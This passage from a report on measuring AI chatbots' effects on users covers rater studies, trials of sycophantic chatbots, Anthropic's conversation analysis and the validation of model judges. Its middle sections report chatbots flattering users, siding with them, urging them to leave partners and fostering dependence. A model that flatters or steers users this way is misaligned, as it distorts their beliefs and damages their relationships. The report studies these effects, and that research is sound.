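Experts seem less easily impressed by length and citations. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions. Winning was less strongly linked to length than in Search Arena (0.14 against 0.33), and less strongly linked to the number of citations (0.04 against 0.21). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, allowing for differences in the models, subjects and content. It found that the researchers had no significant preference for length and tended to prefer answers with fewer citations but a wider variety of sources.

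Hou and colleagues note that the SciArena raters could open the cited sources. The raters' expertise, their access to the sources and the kind of question they asked could each explain the difference from Search Arena. It makes sense for a developer to use expert raters and give them access to the sources, because an expert who can't open a source has to take the citation on trust.

Separate scores for style and substance are also useful, but if one rater gives both, one score may influence the other. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some replies that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made these replies irrelevant but no less accurate, yet raters reported more factual errors in them. The raters may have decided that a reply was bad and then judged everything about it more harshly. One solution is to have different people judge the facts and show them individual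 claims without the surrounding prose.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, asked crowd workers to check single sentences from an AI model's replies, and tested several ways an AI fact-checker could help them. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure, where it was right only 60.5% of the time.

The most useful help for raters was a list of search results and quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made raters less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no significant difference.

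In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. By then, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The raters had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to an average of 13 across the later experiments. Practice, extra time or both could explain their improvement, and a developer can provide both by training raters and not paying them in a way that rewards speed.

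An AI-written critique, which points out possible faults in a reply, gives raters more direction than a list of quotations does. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT found faults better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques can also make raters think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small pilot in which four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have shown all four the same real flaws or anchored their scores. Either way, raters who have read the same critique are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

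Overall accuracy can hide the harm that AI suggestions do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some raters worked alone, and others saw up to three suggested answers from an AI model, with reasons. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time when they worked alone and 61.7% of the time when they saw suggestions. But on questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without suggestions to 20.6% with them.

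For every 100 questions, the model got about 35 wrong. Raters working alone answered about 13 of those correctly, while raters with suggestions answered only about 7. Suggestions added about 5 correct answers on the other 65 questions, which made up for most of the loss, but the result is still bad for a developer who hires people to catch the model's mistakes. The two conditions were not compared in a controlled experiment, so the suggestions may not account for the whole difference. Results were similar for a second form of help, in which the model split a task into parts and filled in most of the answers.

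Developers who want to use such help should therefore include some replies with known faults and check how often raters find the faults that the assistant misses. They can also ask raters to judge each reply first, then show them the critique and let them revise their judgement. This preserves the independent judgement and shows how much the critique changed it.

In the break-up case, an assistant could list each claim the reply makes about the boyfriend next to the parts of the woman's message that support it. The rater would see a forgotten birthday, evenings with friends and a complaint that she is oversensitive listed beside "he is manipulative", and could judge whether they are enough to support the claim. If the woman left out something important, neither the rater nor the assistant would know.

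## Measuring what happens to the people who use a model

Even a careful rater comparing two replies to a woman with an inattentive boyfriend can't see what happens to her afterwards. An outcome study follows the people who use a model and measures what changes for them, such as whether they make up after a quarrel, understand their symptoms or feel lonelier a month later.

### How to build an outcome study

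A developer who wants to know whether flattering relationship advice leaves people worse off than balanced advice can run a randomised trial, in which a computer assigns each participant by chance to a flattering or a balanced chatbot. The two groups then start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would easily produce, the chatbots probably caused the difference. A survey of people who already use flattering chatbots wouldn't settle the question, because those people may have had worse relationships to begin with.

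The meaning of a trial's result depends on the comparison group. A trial of flattering against balanced chatbot advice can show the effect of flattery, but only a third group without a chatbot could show whether both groups might have done better by talking to a friend. Comparison groups also reveal changes that would have happened anyway. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot used earlier conversations with some participants, a survey about others, and no prior information about the rest. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the unpersonalised group, the researchers could easily have attributed the change to personalisation.

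A comparison group matters even more when a product is meant to prevent a problem. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app for US college students, examines whether the app raises well-being or protects students against a decline. If the app only protects them, their scores will stay flat, and the benefit will appear as a drop in the comparison group's scores.

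Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance and register it publicly. Suppose a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which the chatbot affects, and counts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. It then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "effect".

The team also has to follow up everyone, including people who stop taking part. If a blunt chatbot drives away the people it upsets, results from those who stay will make it look less upsetting than it was. How long to wait before measuring depends on the outcome. Willingness to apologise can change within minutes, while effects on a relationship may take months to appear.

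Finally, the trial needs enough people. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. An effect of 0.2 is small: a random person from the better-off group would outscore a random person from the other group only about 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about this many people:

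n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the trial's power. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many, nearly 1,600 per group. If a sixth of the participants drop out, a team has to recruit about 470 per group to finish with 392. Akbulut and colleagues were looking for a larger effect, 0.3, but still aimed for 380 per group because they wanted 90% power and used a stricter threshold to allow for testing several outcomes.

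### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began studying sycophancy after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft break-up texts, according to Stanford (2026). Her team's paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It covers 11 models and three experiments with 2,405 people, up from two experiments with 1,604 people in the 2025 preprint.

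The team first measured how often models take the user's side. Across the 11 models, replies endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people's replies did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected only posts that readers had condemned, which sets the human rate at 0%, and because choosing at random would side with the writer about as often as the models did. On general advice questions, the endorsement rate covers only replies that openly endorsed or criticised the user, which were 885 of 3,027 for a typical model.

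In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human baselines. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had compared AI with outsiders who have no stake in the user's quarrel, because many users treat a chatbot as a neutral second opinion. Friends might well side with the user more often than outsiders do.

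The experiments don't depend on that baseline. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how far they thought they were in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

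| Effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% and −21% | −10% |

In the live chat, the 10% fall was about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, which is closer to behaviour than a rating is. About 75% of them apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, and 50% after a sycophantic one.

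Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality. After the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but the sycophantic version influenced them just as much, so a low rating doesn't mean that a reply has little effect.

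These results have three weaknesses. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the critical replies making people more willing to apologise. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also recorded only what people said they intended to do, minutes after the conversation, and did not check whether they later reconciled.

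In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which Cheng's study lacked. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that some of the difference Cheng's team found came from criticism by the non-sycophantic chatbot. Even so, a developer who chose between Cheng's two chatbots by quality ratings would pick the one whose users were less willing to make peace.

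### Three weeks of flattery

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues deals with two of these weaknesses by adding a neutral chatbot and a longer follow-up. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They picked topics from a list that the researchers had designed around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery was most likely to harm them. Because the underlying model, GPT-4o, tended to agree with users, the researchers used a second pass to remove any leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

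At the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were less satisfied even though they spent as much time with other people as before. They had also become nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

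With an average of 341 people per group, the trial had about a 74% chance of detecting an effect of this size, slightly below the usual target of 80%. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and inflated self-image did not. The three chatbot groups also showed no lasting difference in mood. The fall in satisfaction is plausible, but another team needs to replicate it before developers rely on its size.

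Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice than people with either alternative. Ratings from the conversations alone would therefore not have revealed a problem.

In the team's separate choice experiment, the three chatbots were unlabelled, and 54.6% of participants wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. A developer who records only the choice therefore can't tell whether people wanted to be understood or thought the advice was useful.

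### Thumbs-up ratings and harm

A trial can show causes, but it can't cover the range of things people do with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It examined whether a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The study called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

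A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating unless that rating was severe.

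About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for false beliefs. Problems were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm. In some of these, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, much like the flattering reply in the break-up case.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

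Among users who seemed to have been harmed, those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave far fewer. Some of the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". Their low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified this kind of harm from users' own expressions of regret. Even so, a developer who relies on thumbs ratings may learn of a message that the woman wishes she hadn't sent, if she returns to complain, but won't learn of a false belief about her boyfriend that she still holds.

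Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the high ratings don't prove that people liked the harmful content. People who ask a chatbot for verdicts on their lives may be fonder of it and rate all its replies generously. The pattern held in every subject area, so topic is unlikely to explain it. A developer could test this by randomly giving some users a more balanced reply and comparing the ratings.

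The team also tested whether a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, would push Claude towards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. With more replies to choose from, the share of disempowering ones should have risen if the preference model favoured them and fallen if it penalised them. It hardly changed. So a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reproduce the bias in the users' ratings, but it did not make disempowering replies less common either. The prompts were artificial and the test covered only one company's preference model, so other developers would have to test their own models.

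### When testing the model alone misleads

Bean, Payne and colleagues found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026) that testing a model alone is not enough even for medical questions, which have better answer keys than relationship questions do. Doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the cases to 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

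| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, whichever model they had used. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned model. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without an assigned model.

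Accuracy fell at two points. Participants often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. When a model did suggest the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct. Sometimes the error was plainly the model's. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

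Scores on medical exam questions also poorly predicted which models and cases would go well with real people. However, the participants were acting out a case, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models are also old now, and newer ones may ask better questions. That is a reason to repeat the trial with a current model, since we can't tell from its exam score whether the problem has gone away.

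A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI shows a different gap, between how a chatbot behaves and how its users fare. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

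The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people using the voice versions were less lonely and less dependent at low levels of use. But according to the revised abstract, the trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The chatbot and its users behaved differently from group to group, so an evaluator reading transcripts might have concluded that one version was healthier than another, but the questionnaire results did not support that conclusion.

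People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse results on all four measures. But the trial did not randomly assign how much people used it, so heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are getting lonelier may talk to ChatGPT more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out causes such as the holidays or the season. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the trial also provides little evidence about the effects of assigning people to an hour a day.

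*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, and studies that link intensive companionship use to lower well-being. Both findings could be true if the relief is brief. To test this, researchers would need to assign people to different amounts of use and follow them for months.

### Cost, delay and small effects

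Such trials are expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for an intake survey and five daily sessions, plus a $4 bonus. The total was about $56 a person, or roughly $55,000 for 992 people, before recruitment fees and staff time. The 400 paired comparisons in an earlier example cost about $650. A developer can afford a trial for a major change in how its model gives advice, but not for every candidate version.

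Results can also arrive after the model is no longer in use. Bean and colleagues' paper was published nine months after they submitted it in May 2025. Even the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which ran in early 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. But findings about a behaviour can still be useful for newer models. If taking the user's side makes people less willing to apologise, a developer can use a transcript test like ImpactBench's to check within a day how often its new model takes the user's side. It still has to repeat the trial occasionally, because a newer model might combine agreement with better advice, or flatter in ways the old test doesn't detect.

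The effects are also often small. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect on each person can add up across hundreds of millions of users. This is fair if the effect lasts and occurs in ordinary use, but their participants discussed doubtful decisions four times a week, which most users probably don't do.

A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people, which an ordinary trial is unlikely to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A trial with 1,000 people would include one or two such users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that doubled the rate to 0.3%, a developer would need about 15,600 people in each group. Large surveys of transcripts, like Anthropic's, are better at finding rare problems, and a trial can then focus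 on the people most at risk.

### Who decides what counts as a good outcome

Measuring outcomes can be criticised as paternalistic. Most people in the choice experiment preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. A developer that withholds it because a trial found lower social satisfaction puts the researchers' idea of a good life above the users' own choice. The outcomes measured can also be questionable. Willingness to apologise is good after most family quarrels, but someone with a violent partner may need to stop apologising.

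Users' choices may not match everything they say they want. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people asking for advice considered emotional support and recognition much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information equally from both. Yet the sycophantic chatbot that most people chose stood out for emotional support and recognition, while its information was no better than the neutral chatbot's. The people who chose the chatbot were not the people asked what they valued, and someone can want more support from friends and still enjoy some from a chatbot. But a developer who considers only which chatbot people choose ignores what users said about where support matters most to them.

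People also can't weigh an effect they haven't noticed. The Claude users who had acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so their thumbs-up ratings aren't informed consent. Telling users about a measured effect respects their choice more than hiding it does.

It is best to judge outcomes by the user's own standards. Sharma and colleagues define harm by whether people's judgements and actions fit their own values, and warn that a well-meaning AI which substitutes its own values can disempower users too. On this view, researchers running a trial shouldn't count either staying with the boyfriend or leaving him as a success in itself. They could ask the woman before the conversation what she hopes to achieve. Some months later, they could ask whether she achieved it, whether the decision felt like hers, and whether she would want the same kind of advice again. Developers can also train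 models on these later judgements instead of first impressions.

This reply is weaker when researchers choose the outcome themselves, as they did with social satisfaction. Regret is also an imperfect measure, because the woman may regret a sound decision during a lonely month, or never regret one that she based on false beliefs about her boyfriend. A trial should therefore ask her more than once, and separately check whether what the chatbot told her was accurate.

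## Using models as judges and simulated users

Asking the woman several times over several months is too slow for a developer with a dozen candidate models to compare this week. Having experts read transcripts is slow too. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), mental health professionals took a median of 82 minutes to rate 20 short replies to people seeking help. At that pace, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations.

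Developers use a model judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. Many also use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in a test conversation. Experts write the scoring criteria and check a sample of the verdicts instead of reading every output.

### From persona to score

VERA-MH, a benchmark from the American mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 personas. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk, with 30 personas at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. Each persona also has an age, a history and a tendency to disclose or hide suicidal thoughts. A language model plays the persona and talks with the chatbot for up to 30 turns, and the team recommends two conversations per persona. The team decided against paying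 people to play the personas because that is expensive and raises ethical questions.

A model judge then reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, one at a time and mostly yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. In each area, questions about the most serious failures come first. A "yes" to one of them settles the rating, and the chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure. In early versions the judge received the whole rubric at once, and the team couldn't tell why it had chosen a rating. Asking one question at a time solved this and made both the clinicians and the judges more consistent.

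The judge receives only the text of the conversation, so the score doesn't reflect whether the chatbot's app would have shown the user a pop-up with a helpline number.

### HealthBench and MentalHealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies model judging to medicine more broadly. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*. The model under test answers the last message of a finished conversation, without a simulated user, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion in the rubric.

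OpenAI tested this judge against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of truly met criteria that it found. A judge that always answered "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of about 0.44.

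GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. On the same data, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and 0.672 for the physicians when each was compared with the others. A judge can agree with physicians more than they agree with one another, without being a better doctor, if it stays close to the typical view while each physician sometimes departs from it.

Such a result is not guaranteed. The judges in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, scored between 0.667 and 0.674 on 52 of the original cases, below the 0.728 agreement among physicians on those cases. OpenAI's test also covered only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, not those physicians wrote for a single conversation. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the 34 general ones, so a judge that does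 well on one kind still needs testing on the other.

In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which it developed with mental health experts because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. The benchmark covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. According to an AI-generated news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation.

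Clinicians' criteria may still leave out things that matter to users. For *K-Bench* (2026), another mental health benchmark, the panel that decided what to measure included people who had been patients of human therapists or had used AI for support. The panel chose to assess the whole conversation, not just whether a chatbot detects a crisis.

### When judges miss what clinicians see

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested VERA-MH's judge on 90 simulated conversations, each rated by three clinicians. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81, but this comparison favours the judge because a majority verdict is less erratic than one clinician's opinion. When the researchers counted the judge as an additional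 rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would have.

A model judge can agree well with the majority overall and still miss dangerous replies. The majority saw high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four judges tested caught between 77% and 85% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most with the majority (0.82) but caught the fewest, 82, while GPT-5.2 agreed less (0.78) and caught the most, 90. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a developer that wants to find dangerous replies should still choose a judge by how many of them the judge misses.

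The study's authors and clinicians all worked for Spring Health. Shared training and habits may have increased the clinicians' agreement, so the result needs repeating with people outside the company.

CounselBench found much worse results for model judges. Li and colleagues took 100 real questions from a counselling forum and collected four answers to each, three from AI models and one from a therapist. Five professionals rated every answer, and then nine model judges did the same. Most of the model judges gave higher marks than the professionals did, especially for factual accuracy. All of them gave every source the best possible mark for avoiding toxic language, even where professionals had flagged harmful passages. When asked to identify problem sentences, most model judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong ones that at least two professionals had marked.

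The paper also reports that every judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4, whereas the professionals ranked it below. This is weak evidence against the judges because the professionals' average scores for the two models were nearly equal, at 3.26 and 3.28 out of 5.

In a second test, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending medication or sounding judgemental. Nine models gave 1,080 answers, and other professionals found the targeted fault in about 26% of them. A judge that always answered "no fault" would therefore have been right about 74% of the time. The eight model judges were right between 63% and 74% of the time, so none clearly did better. Their best F1 score was 0.50.

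The judges may have done so much better on VERA-MH because of what its questions were about. This is a more likely reason than the narrowness of the questions, since the second CounselBench test also used yes-or-no questions, with definitions and an example. It is easy to check the text of a reply for a crisis line, but whether the reply sounds apathetic depends on how a distressed person would hear it. The break-up case needs both kinds of question. A judge can probably check whether the chatbot asked what the woman wants, but deciding whether it "slants information to push one option" is closer to the judgements that went wrong in CounselBench.

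Switching to a newer model may not fix these faults. In the second CounselBench test, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 both had an F1 of 0.49. On VERA-MH, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of clinicians no better than the older GPT-4o, although it missed the fewest harmful replies.

### How to validate a judge

Suppose a developer wants a judge to flag conversations in which the chatbot makes the user's decision for her. The developer should draw a random sample of conversations and have at least three people label each one, without seeing the judge's labels or one another's. It can then compare the judge's labels with each person's in the same way it compares the people's labels with each other.

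Researchers who use a model as a judge should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged 159 answers. The researchers scored each physician against a reference made from the other two physicians' judgements, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The model judge would pass if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' mean. The second condition is flawed because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the test easier to pass. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a fixed minimum would avoid this.

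Agreement among people is a poor standard for a model judge when they agree very little. In research described by Stanford (2026), experts often disagreed about whether AI replies on mental health were safe, most of all when the user was suicidal. A model judge could agree with these experts as much as they agree with each other and still be of little use. The developer then has to clarify the criterion or the test cases before working on the judge.

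Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that unusual physicians were not the cause, since removing the votes of the seven most extreme ones lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. So in the break-up case, stating in the transcript whether the woman wants an opinion might settle many disputes, unless the test is meant to check whether the chatbot asks.

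Sorting the disagreements by type can reveal biases that don't show in the totals. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o rated a reply as less dangerous than a clinician did in 61 of 1,350 comparisons and as more dangerous in 53. It was harsher than the majority about guiding users to human help (10 harsher ratings against 4 more lenient) but more lenient about whether the chatbot had asked about suicide (8 more lenient against 5 harsher). These counts are small, but if the pattern held in a larger sample, training on the judge's scores would push a chatbot to recite helplines and do less to make it ask about suicide.

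A developer has to repeat the check when the model under test changes. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians were also most consistent on GPT-4o, and early practice rounds suggested that longer, more complex replies were harder to rate. A retrained model that writes longer replies could therefore be harder to judge than its predecessor.

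The choice of judge also affects scores. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores 0.077 above the overall average and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave scores 0.045 below it. This 0.122 difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifteenth models. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a model could easily mistake the resulting change in score for progress.

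### Correcting the count

A judge with known errors can still give a useful estimate of how often something happens. Suppose it flags 9% of conversations as making the user's decision. From human labels, the developer knows that it catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. If the true rate is p, then

0.09 = 0.80p + 0.03(1 − p)

so p = (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 7.8%. In 10,000 conversations, that means 779 true cases, of which the judge finds 623 and misses 156. It also flags 277 innocent conversations. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, which is why the corrected rate is close to the original 9% even though almost a third of the flags are wrong.

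The estimate depends heavily on the 3%. If it came from 200 innocent conversations, of which the judge flagged 6, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The true rate could then be anywhere from 3.5% to 9.7%, even if the other figures are exact. Developers therefore need plenty of human labels for conversations that the judge did not flag. For example, when Flathers and colleagues built their test set, a language model searched HealthBench for mental health conversations, and clinicians then reviewed its selections along with 150 conversations it had ruled out. The clinicians thought 9 of the 150, or 6%, belonged in the set. Since the model had ruled out 4,359 conversations, it may have missed around 260.

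The correction can also hide a failure to improve. Suppose the judge flags 6% after the model is retrained, down from 9%. Using the judge's old error rates, the estimated true rate halves to 3.9%. But if the new model pushes users more subtly and the judge now catches only half of the true cases, the true rate is 6.4%, and most of the apparent improvement is not real.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, measures the judge's error on the conversations being evaluated instead of relying on old error rates. The developer runs the judge on every conversation and has people label a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's average score over all conversations, plus the average of the human score minus the judge's score in the sample.

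Suppose the judge flags 9% of 10,000 conversations, and clinicians also label a random 500 of them. In those 500, the clinicians find 39 true cases and the judge flags 45, so the judge's rate is too high by 6/500, or 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 9% gives an estimate of 7.8%. If the judge missed 8 of the true cases and wrongly flagged 14 others, the 95% margin is about ±1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of about ±2.4 points, and the developer would need around 750 labels to reach ±1.9. A more accurate judge would save more human labels.

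A bad judge widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate, provided that the sample is random. A developer who sends clinicians only the conversations that look difficult breaks this condition. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it reproduces any mistake the clinicians share.

### Other faults of judges

Judges may prefer replies in their own style, which would favour models from the same developer. This preference is easy to confuse with a judge's general leniency or harshness. In the *HealthBench-Psych* study, the raw scores seemed to show that some judges strongly favoured their own developer's models and others marked them down heavily. These biases shrank to within the range of chance once the researchers adjusted for how harshly each judge scored all models. The study covered only three judges and one medical specialty, so it can't rule out such a preference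 elsewhere. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judges' verdicts, which also reduces the influence of any single judge.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its instructions. For the same transcript, a judge could answer "no" to both "Did the chatbot pressure her to leave?" and "Did the chatbot respect her choice?", even though the questions may seem like opposites. Running a few hundred transcripts through two or three versions of the prompt shows how much the wording changes the rate of flags, which rerunning the same prompt doesn't show. GPT-4o's agreement with itself over five runs of VERA-MH was 0.98, but it still missed harmful replies.

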